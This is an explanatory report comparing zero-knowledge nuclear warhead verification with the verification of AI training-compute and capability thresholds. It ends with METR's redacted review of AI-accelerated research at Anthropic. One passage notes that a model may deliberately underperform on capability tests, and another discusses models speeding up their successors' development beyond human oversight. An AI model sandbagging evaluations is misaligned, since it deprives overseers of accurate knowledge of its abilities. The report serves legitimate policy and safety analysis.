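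The Princeton group first simulated the method on the British Test Object, a set of nested shells that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. It contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material. Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten with lead in a simulation with 367 detectors and an N_max of 1,000.

They then set a limit on how far the counts could stray from N_max before an item failed. The limit would wrongly reject 5 percent of genuine items, and they proposed testing every rejected item again. At that limit, their best statistical test needed 60 to 65 detectors to detect the lead more than 99 percent of the time. Other tests needed up to 150.

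Replacing all the tungsten with lead is easy to detect. Glaser and Goldston also simulated removing a 36-degree segment of the outer ring, which contained 543 grams, or 7 percent, of the tungsten. This affects only the detectors behind the gap, so noise matters more. Each detector's count typically fluctuates by 3.2 percent when N_max is 1,000 and by 1.4 percent when it is 5,000.

The 2016 experiment used real neutrons but much simpler objects, two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium. Philippe and colleagues arranged the cubes under a cover and placed seven bubble detectors behind them. For each arrangement they added up ten exposures, which gave an N_max of 1,191. Their test statistic should be around 7 for a match, since there were seven detectors.

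| Arrangement under the cover | Test statistic | Probability of a value at least this high from a true match |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.60 | 47% |
| Left and right reversed | 453.35 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 1.3% |

The last row shows that comparing warheads with a template still requires a threshold. The aluminium cube is caught if the parties reject anything with a probability below 5 percent, but passes if they lower the limit to 1 percent to spare the host false alarms. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes this small. Because the limit applies to how well two objects match, the parties can discuss it without mentioning any object's mass. They still have to decide how large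 a difference between two warheads matters, and because manufacturing varies, the answer depends partly on the host's production.

The noise in the experiment's results was not fully zero-knowledge. The host had calculated the preloads from its own radiographs of the reference, and random errors in those radiographs added a term to the variance of the results that depended on the secret image. An inspector who saw enough genuine items could in principle have exploited this term, but the host can make it as small as it likes by taking more radiographs beforehand.

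### Telling isotopes apart

The experiment used no uranium or plutonium, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Neutrons of 14 MeV reveal shape well, but they interact similarly with different isotopes of an element. A host might therefore replace a pit with one of the same shape made from reactor-grade plutonium. Glaser and Goldston proposed a second beam of much slower neutrons and simulated it on plutonium balls containing 93.7 and 81.2 percent plutonium-239.

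Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have designed experiments to address this problem. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slow neutrons, which each isotope absorbs strongly at its own characteristic energies. The host puts a filter in the beam without telling the inspector its composition. The inspector sees the combined spectrum of the filter and the item, and checks whether it stays the same when a new item replaces the reference.

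The reference object was a cylinder of nine parts molybdenum to one part tungsten, which stood in for the two main isotopes of weapons plutonium. Measurements of about five minutes distinguished it from cylinders with proportions of 50:50 and 10:90. A box with the same thicknesses of metal as the cylinder passed when it faced the beam but failed when turned 45 or 90 degrees. The host needs a new filter for each angle, because otherwise an inspector could learn about the object's shape by comparing measurements from different angles.

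The method is hard to use on a complete weapon. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that 6.5 centimetres of explosive would let through only about one slow neutron in a thousand, so they assume the parties remove the pit first. That adds a dismantlement step that both sides have to watch.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) continued this work with analogue circuits and real uranium, using highly enriched uranium as the reference and depleted uranium as the fake. They put a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, and the inspector saw only two counts, one for each agreed interval of arrival times. Only 15 of the roughly 500 electronic parts handled the raw signal.

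The parties would have to negotiate those intervals in advance. The intervals correspond to the energies at which particular isotopes absorb neutrons. These energies are published, so the only possible secret is which isotopes are worth checking. Kowitt and colleagues leave open how inspectors would authenticate the detector, its power supply and the neutron generator. They also cite a recent study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines a zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning, so interest in the approach extends beyond the United States.

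### What a mismatch exposes

The zero-knowledge guarantee covers only genuine items. If an item differs from the reference, a detector's average total is

N_max + (N_item − N_exp)

The part in brackets is a real difference between two objects, and an array of detectors shows where the difference is. Glaser and colleagues regard this as a deterrent, because a host that cheats may expose its own secrets. But an honest host that makes a mistake may expose its secrets too.

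In September 2014, a panel of specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control met at Sandia to examine the *Nature* paper. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) presents their conclusions. If the operators place a warhead slightly off its intended position, every internal edge shows up as too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. If the generator delivers too few neutrons, part of the preload remains visible. If it never switches on, the inspector sees the entire preload and can calculate the secret image. Even errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many.

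The panel also wanted to see the equipment reject something, since otherwise an inspector couldn't be sure that it was measuring anything. Every item could pass because the containers were empty and the preloads flat. But a rejection reveals part of the preload, so the inspector's most natural test conflicts with the host's need for secrecy.

The panel itself suggested some remedies. The host could tip all the detectors into a box before anyone counts them, so that the inspector learns that some counts are wrong but not where they occurred. Glaser and colleagues had suggested much the same in 2013, since their statistical tests don't use the detectors' positions. The panel cautioned that even the spread of the wrong counts might reveal something. To check the neutron dose, both sides in the 2016 protocol monitor the source with their own instruments. The inspector can also choose detectors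 afterwards, clear their bubbles and expose them again to check that they work.

Glaser and Goldston deal with honest mistakes by letting the host look first. The parties photograph the detectors but leave the film undeveloped. The host then examines the detectors in private and releases them if they contain only N_max and noise. The inspector can compare them with the photographs to check that nobody changed them. This protects the host well, but Marleau and colleagues warn that an inspector gains less from choosing the preloads if the host can withhold results. A host that presented a fake could blame a misplaced container, so the parties would need a rule that a withheld result leads to another measurement.

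The panel also objected that repetition would take too long. A computer can repeat a cryptographic proof thousands of times, but each warhead measurement might take tens of minutes to hours. At one comparison per round, reaching 99 percent confidence takes seven rounds for each item. The panel had asked for a calculation for ten objects at once, and the result largely resolves this objection.

Despite these criticisms, the panel thought an inspector's last-minute choice could be valuable with any kind of detector, because it makes rigged equipment less useful to the host. Sandia later built its own version. In *Practical Implementation of a Zero Knowledge Protocol for Warhead Verification*, Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster (2017) report that they built and demonstrated a warhead confirmation system.

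### Templates on punched cards

In the bubble protocol, the reference warhead must be available at every inspection. A stored template needs the reference only once, but with TRIS the inspector can never see any part of the template. In 2020, Glaser and colleagues proposed a stored template that the host could reveal a little at a time.

The gamma-ray spectrum is divided into 12 equal bins, and the 12 counts are recorded as holes in a punched card. A simple machine reads the card and displays its hash, which would change completely if anyone altered a single hole. The inspector writes down the hash when the card is first used with a trusted reference, and checks that it is the same at each later inspection. The host also punches 208 positions at random. Without them, an inspector might discover the template by trying every plausible one until the hash matched.

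The test resembles the one in TRIS:

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Glaser and colleagues used a limit of 30, which a genuine item should exceed about once in a thousand measurements. In a bin with 8,000 counts, a difference of about 490, or 6 percent, would fail an item. They measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, for two to three minutes each time, and it passed every time. They did not test a set of real warheads, whose small differences would raise the values. They expect the parties to negotiate the limit.

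The host reveals part of the template by laying a mask with windows over the card. The card holds each count as a binary number, so a count with no holes in its leftmost positions must be below a certain power of two. One mask shows that four of the bins each contain fewer than 8,192 counts, out of a total of 262,144. Another uncovers the full count in the bin dominated by a known calibration source, so the inspector can check that nobody has disturbed the calibration.

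Each window makes a limit public, and the host has to choose that limit as carefully as a mass threshold. If the host always cut the windows as low as possible, an inspector who saw a limit of 8,192 could conclude that the true count was at least 4,096. The host can start with a mask that covers everything and open windows in it as relations improve.

### How to know that the reference is genuine

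In Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013), Glaser said, "You just need to know that one warhead is good." That condition is the hardest to meet. Marleau and colleagues mainly criticized matching for showing only that objects are alike. If the host supplied the reference, every item might match it perfectly because all the containers, including the reference, were empty. The panel saw no way to do without a reference that the inspector trusts for some reason other than matching.

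The usual way to get a genuine reference warhead is to take one from a deployed missile, where a host has most reason to keep real weapons. Engel and Danagoulian describe an unannounced visit to a missile base, where the two sides pick a weapon at random, seal it and accompany it to the test site. But the panel noted that the host might have installed a few fakes for the inspectors to find.

The panel itself suggested taking several warheads from different missiles and comparing them with each other. Suppose a host has put identical fakes on one missile in ten. A single warhead picked at random would be fake 10 percent of the time. Three would all be genuine about 73 percent of the time, all fake 0.1 percent of the time, and mismatched otherwise. If all three match, the odds are therefore about 730 to one that they are genuine. To have a good chance of passing off fakes, the host would need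 to put them on most of its missiles, which would leave it with few working weapons.

Custody is more difficult. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, emphasise that inspectors must be sure of the reference's identity at every bubble measurement, so somebody has to guard a complete warhead between inspections, possibly for decades. Glaser and colleagues had already written that an inspector need not measure the reference every time, because the possibility of a measurement may be enough to deter a host from preparing false preloads. The reference must still be available if the inspector asks for it. With a signed or punched template, the parties need to guard only the data, but they must also trust the machine that reads it.

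After the 2016 experiment, Princeton University (2016) still listed how to obtain and confirm a reference warhead as an important unresolved question. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* also leaves the question open, on the grounds that a full solution requires classified knowledge of how a country has kept custody of its stockpile.

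Each type of warhead needs its own reference, and the missile solution doesn't work for retired types that exist only in storage. For those types, the parties could first put the proposed reference through an attribute test. A machine behind an information barrier might confirm that it contains more than 500 grams of weapons-grade plutonium, and the parties would record its template only after that. Masks could serve a similar purpose, since Glaser and colleagues suggest that limits on the counts might help confirm limits on the plutonium mass.

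Checking the reference item's attributes again requires a public threshold, set at a minimum value that the host can safely publish. But the host has to expose only one item of each type to the attribute equipment, rather than every item, and the parties can spend days examining it with several instruments to reduce the measurement error.

But a mistake about the reference affects every later comparison. If the host offers a dummy with 600 grams of weapons-grade plutonium as the reference, and it passes a 500-gram threshold, even the most precise template system will accept a thousand identical dummies.

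## Thresholds on AI training compute

Template matching needs a trusted reference item. AI developers have no equivalent because they build each new model to differ from the last, so rules for AI have relied on thresholds instead. The most common threshold applies to *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

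A developer might want to prove that a training run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model's size, data or training method. In this case the developer is the host, and the inspector may be a regulator or another government.

### The figures in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). A provider may contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP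 helps define which models count as general-purpose (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*).

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a US federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A new president revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

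European legislators wanted to find the models most likely to cause large-scale harm. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). As an example of the risk, the European Commission says that models could make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. Compute is a rough guide to capability, and developers know the figure early because they allocate compute before training starts (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). Erben and colleagues add that compute correlates with cost, so a threshold concentrates regulation on the companies with the most resources.

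None of these reasons concerns secrecy. The AI Act's threshold is used to select models for supervision. Unlike the 500-gram floor for plutonium, it was not chosen so that disclosing a pass would be harmless to the developer.

The EU figure dates from 2023. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave the figure as 10²⁵ in its version of 27 July 2026. The EU's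 AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### Proving a total while hiding the run

Ansari finds that regulators have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. To check a figure, an outsider would need facts that developers often hide. One way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Another, for ordinary models, is to multiply six by the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, also called weights) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

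In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, described how a developer could prove a limit on the total and keep such facts private. The design arranges hashes (short fingerprints of data) in a tree, so that the developer can later show that one number belongs to a set without showing the rest. The procedure runs as follows:

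1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the starting weights, the dataset and a private specification of the training procedure. The developer also publishes a limit, such as 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. The inspector picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the result follows from the specification, which ties the published hash to real hardware.
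3. During training, the chips hash six arrays of numbers in every layer of the model at every step. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, so nobody can change an early one without changing all the later ones.
4. Devices that the inspector installs on the cables between machines hash the traffic as an independent record.
5. After training, the inspector signs the end of the chain and then reveals a random number that it had fixed in advance. The number determines which steps, layers and entries the developer must open.
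6. The developer reruns those steps from stored weights. A program called a zero-knowledge virtual machine checks the results against the hashes and produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes.
7. Each proof also updates a running total of operations and confirms that the total is within the limit.

The developer learns the inspector's choice only after publishing every hash, so it can't confine its cheating to parts that nobody will check. If a fraction f of the entries in an array is wrong, the chance that k random checks miss them all is

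(1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 percent of entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 checks all miss them is about 10⁻²⁰. The protection across a whole run is weaker. If 1 percent of the steps are false and the inspector samples 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every false one is about 4 in 100,000. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, a sample of 1,000 would miss it 99 percent of the time.

To exceed a compute limit, a developer has to cheat on a larger scale, which is easier to catch. A model bigger than declared has arrays of the wrong shape, and extra training steps produce extra traffic on the cables. If the developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, seven random checks would expose it with 99 percent probability. Detecting 10 percent more data than declared with the same probability would take 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs needed to check a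 compute limit alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run.

### Measured, estimated and missing parts

Most of the expense comes from making training exactly repeatable. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, and they normally use whatever order is convenient. The rerun has to match the original to the last digit, so the order must be fixed.

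Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this overhead on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. Training slowed by 1.6 percent with short passages of text and by 8.2 percent with passages four times as long. They estimate that hashing would add another 0.5 to 1.5 percent. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they therefore estimate a total overhead of about 2 to 10 percent, or $2–10 million of a $100 million cost.

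This estimate extrapolates from a model nearly 60 times smaller. Larger runs also split single layers across several chips, and the repeatable methods available for that reduce communication speed between chips by at least 64 percent. A purpose-built program might recover the lost speed, but so far it is only a proposal.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They put the alternative, custom chips with verification built in, at six to ten years. Their own schedule depends on thirteen open problems:

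| Area | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics of the proof | 3 | Prove the backward pass, in which a model adjusts to its errors |
| Repeatable computation | 2 | Keep the slowdown of one key operation below 5 percent for long texts |
| Trustworthy hardware | 4 | Build an open device that hashes traffic at 400 gigabits per second |
| Other kinds of training | 3 | Cover models that use only some of their parameters for each token |
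| Software tools | 1 | Convert ordinary training code into the private specification |

The backward pass is the riskiest part. Nobody had proved it in zero knowledge for a complete language model using the arithmetic that chips actually perform, and a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign. Existing systems do something easier. One of them can prove in under 15 minutes that a 13-billion-parameter model produced a particular output, but it first converts the numbers to a form in which arithmetic is exact, so it verifies a slightly different calculation from the one the chips carried out.

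The design also does not yet handle models that activate only some of their parameters, reinforcement learning after the main training, or runs spread over several data centres. Leading developers use all three, so even a working version of the basic design would miss many of the runs that a limit should cover.

### A check inside the data centre

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, considers an agreement between rival states that have the world's best hackers. Cankaya proposes starting with guarded equipment and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature.

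Devices called network taps copy the traffic between AI servers. The inspector receives only signed hashes of this traffic, and the developer stores the traffic itself. Later the inspector demands a random sample. The developer feeds the stored data into an isolated group of computers, which rerun the work and release an answer in a format both sides have agreed on. Confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

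The isolated computers form an information barrier, so they raise the same conflict between certification and authentication. Cankaya tries to resolve it by having several simple devices from different manufacturers compute the same hashes, so that the parties can compare the results. The developer also gets a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can recompute the hashes and detect a hidden message. The only components that both sides must trust are analogue ones, which inspectors can examine directly.

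Guards would control who enters the data centre, and sensors would monitor for suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, and to use parts already on sale so that installation takes weeks or months. Nobody has built the system, and Cankaya published the draft to attract corrections.

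Both proposals also risk false rejections. Chips occasionally make errors without warning, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. A run of ten million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 errors, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and each could look like cheating. A cheat could also disguise deliberate changes as accidents. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance to investigate any mismatch in stages, each disclosing more than the one before, until they can attribute it to a fault or to malice.

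### What a true statement tells a rival

Suppose these systems work perfectly and a developer proves that a run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival had estimated that the run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with a uniform distribution over log₁₀ compute, so it thought the ranges below and above 10²⁶ were equally likely. The rival therefore gave the proof a probability P = 1/2 of succeeding. The proof conveys −log₂ P = 1 bit and rules out everything from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

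Other statements about the same run would convey more or less:

| What the rival learns | Probability beforehand | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 | 0 |
| Below 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Below 10²⁶ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Below 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1/4 | 2 |
| The total, to within a range 1 percent wide | About 1/460 | About 9 |

The answer depends on how likely the rival thought each total was beforehand. If it considered every total between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ equally likely on a linear scale, it would have put the probability of a total above 10²⁶ at ten-elevenths. The same proof would then convey about 3.5 bits.

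The last row of the table matters because the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues makes the running total of operations public. The proof hides the weights, the data and the specification, but anyone who reads the final total learns much more than whether it was below the limit. The number of steps and the training schedule are also public, so a rival could divide the total by the number of steps to get the operations per step, then use an estimate of the model's size to work out how many tokens the developer processed in each step.

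The developer could probably avoid this leak by publishing only a hash of the running total, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the total is below the limit. The number of steps would be harder to hide, because the chain of hashes has an entry for each step. The developer could perhaps hide it by adding empty entries, though this would make the process less efficient.

### "At least" and "at most"

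A warhead host proves that an item contains at least a certain amount of plutonium. A developer that notifies the European Commission similarly claims that its model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If everyone already assumes that a leading developer uses far more, the notification reveals nothing new about the total.

A developer under a compute limit has to prove that it used at most a certain amount, which puts an upper bound on its strength. A rival that sees the proof may conclude that it is ahead, or learn how much compute it would need to get ahead. The isotopic ratio test for plutonium also uses a maximum, but a low ratio is a sign of good weapons material, so passing the test doesn't expose a weakness.

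An "at most" claim is harmless only if rivals already know that the total can't exceed the stated limit. They could work this out from the developer's hardware. For example, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision normally used for training, so a cluster of 16,384 H100s can't exceed about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A rival that was sure of the cluster's size and the length of the run would learn nothing from a proof that the total was below that figure, but in practice rivals are rarely sure of either.

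No public fact comparable to the 500-gram floor covers AI training runs in general. One government department knows the mass of every US pit and can issue a statement that holds for all of them, whereas each AI developer decides what to disclose about its own models, and many disclose little. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, among companies with specialised reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. Meta has published the total training compute for Llama 3.1 405B, so confirming that it was "below 10²⁶" would reveal nothing new, but that figure doesn't cover Meta's next model.

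Incentives can also turn an upper bound into an estimate. A developer that gains from every extra operation has good reason to stop just short of a legal limit, whereas weapon designers have no reason to make pits that weigh just over 500 grams. If the rival assumes that the developer used at least 90 percent of the 10²⁶ FLOP it was allowed, the rival's range narrows to between 9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and it gains more than 5 bits of information over its original estimate. Most of that information comes from the rival's reasoning about incentives, so better cryptography would not prevent the rival from gaining it.

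### How growth changes the information

Unlike the mass of a warhead's pit, the compute used to train leading AI models keeps rising. Ansari reports that it has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. At that rate, it rises tenfold in about 20 months.

Suppose the rival raises its whole estimate at the same pace. After ten months, it expects a new run to use between 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It now sees only a one-quarter chance that the developer can prove "below 10²⁶", so a successful proof conveys 2 bits instead of 1. After 15 months the proof conveys 3 bits, and after 20 months the rival would have thought such a small run impossible. The developer proves the same claim each time, but later proofs show more clearly that it has fallen behind. A claim of "at least 10²⁵", by contrast, becomes less informative as larger runs become normal.

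A developer that accepts a binding limit of 10²⁶ operations reveals that it plans to stay below it, and later proofs only confirm this to a rival that already believed it. If the parties raise the limit as technology advances, they have to negotiate again each time. A developer that refuses a particular figure during these negotiations may reveal the size of the run it is planning, just as a host can reveal a pit's mass by refusing a threshold.

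### Compute that nobody declares

A proof about one training run does not cover a run in another building. Inspectors can examine only what the host presents, so undeclared compute poses the same problem as an undeclared warhead.

A developer could also hide compute in the starting weights of a declared run. Suppose it secretly spends 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP training a model, then declares a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that continues from those weights. The declared run stays under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although the model took 1.4 × 10²⁶ in total. In the zero-knowledge design, the developer has to fix its starting weights in advance but does not yet have to prove where they came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that proof to a later version.

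The legal definition can leave room for similar behaviour, such as using a large model to write training data for a small one, or merging several models into one. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to the weights of the deployed model, with specific exclusions. A machine can count operations exactly once the parties agree on which ones belong to the model, whereas the mass of plutonium is already well defined but hard to measure.

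Some tools for finding hidden compute already exist. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now, because they include chip-hours, power use and network traffic. But each company sees only its own customers, and a developer can divide its work among several companies or use its own chips. Software has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on developers that disguise their work. Electricity use and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing.

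H100 chips also contain counters that record operations. Manufacturers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Tamper-resistant meters on chips still need research. Because technical tools leave gaps, Erben and colleagues also discuss protecting whistleblowers who report undeclared runs.

### How useful the nuclear comparison is

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a method for checking AI training must exist before governments begin to negotiate. They cite inspections of nuclear material and chemical plants as evidence that credible agreements usually depend on verification. They contrast these with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had no verification system since it came into force in 1975. The Trilateral Initiative gives their argument some support, because its political backing ended while questions about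 the equipment were still open.

Following the IAEA's standard, Ansari argues that equipment for monitoring AI need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. But Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters on chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and the few manufacturers that could install the meters today may no longer control the supply.

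Sealing plutonium in a monitored store takes it out of use, whatever its origin, but a developer that proves a training run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP still has all its chips and can start another run the next day. A limit on single runs therefore has no counterpart to the Trilateral Initiative's modest claim. To have a similar effect, an agreement would have to limit or monitor the chips themselves.

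Cankaya accepts the comparison with arms control but doubts that inspectors should verify a total. Total training compute, or the split between training and use, would show little about whether a state was secretly developing or deploying AI. Cankaya therefore wants evidence identifying each piece of work the chips do, which inspectors could check against many rules. That would make cheating harder but put much more of the developer's confidential data behind the barrier.

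Erben and colleagues raise a different doubt, about how well training compute still tracks capability. Models can now improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, and developers train models on data generated by other models. Better algorithms also achieve more with the same compute. They therefore recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, rather than to track a fixed level of capability over time.

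## Thresholds on AI capability

Regulators worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a rough guide to that. Developers have therefore also included capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as guidelines that specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

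A developer announcing that a new model is below a capability threshold is like a host declaring what a sealed container holds. The developer has the evidence but can't publish all of it, because some would help attackers and some would help competitors.

### Johnson's requirements applied to AI

Johnson wanted a warhead attribute to be relevant, measurable, negotiable and limited. Capability levels are relevant because they are defined directly by the harm, but they meet the other three criteria less well.

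Some capabilities can be measured, though doing so is expensive. For biological weapons, the Forum describes an experiment in which novices simulate the core steps, some with a model and some without, and testers compare the success rates. Suppose each group has 40 people, and 10 percent succeed without the model and 25 percent with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but the 95 percent margin of error is about 16 points, so the model might have no effect or might raise the rate by 30 points. Even with an exact figure, somebody would still have to judge how large an increase is intolerable.

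Negotiating a threshold is awkward because a published list of the steps to be tested could serve as instructions for making a weapon. The parties can openly discuss the kind of weapon but not the details of the test, much as two governments can discuss the mass of a pit but not an undisclosed material in it. Verification also requires a wide range of evidence, because evaluators have to try many tasks to find out what a model can do and may need to know how the developer trained it.

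Capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have used poor instructions or tools, or the model may have underperformed deliberately. The TRADS detector also gave a lower bound, on plutonium mass, which was what a host needed to support a claim of "at least 500 grams". A developer that claims its model is below a capability threshold needs an upper bound, so it has to argue that its testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

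### When the level concerns research itself

The argument matters even more when the threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Some governments and developers fear that models could help build their successors faster than people can oversee the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal this speedup and that direct evidence has to come from inside companies. The paper also describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced research results about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. A test that every new model passes can't show how far above the threshold a model is.

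Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of automation supported it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

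By August, Anthropic was much closer to a threshold. Its public report said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

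No measurement could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2 here. If the typical error were, say, 0.3, a reading of 1.97 would leave about a 46 percent chance that the true factor was above 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the company was at 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

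In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### METR's redacted assessment

METR published that review on 5 November 2026 alongside a longer study of research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

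METR's evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmark gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Their overall judgement also drew on evidence that readers can't assess for themselves.

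Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and state which findings depended on that information.

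The reason for secrecy is plausible, because a rival could copy a training method if a chart showed that it had doubled the pace of progress. But the published conclusions also help rivals. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Both findings would help a competitor choose between more chips and better research tools.

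Describing a redaction can reveal some of what it hides, just as a database's refusal to answer can be a clue. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without disclosing the sensitive information, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The balance between secrecy and evidence shifted within a year. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found that the company's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. According to Brinsa, METR wrote of the 2026 assessment that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

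A committee of the British parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report or the missing information. White conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

### What one sentence tells a competitor

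Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended filing for its share sale on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold. It based that conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

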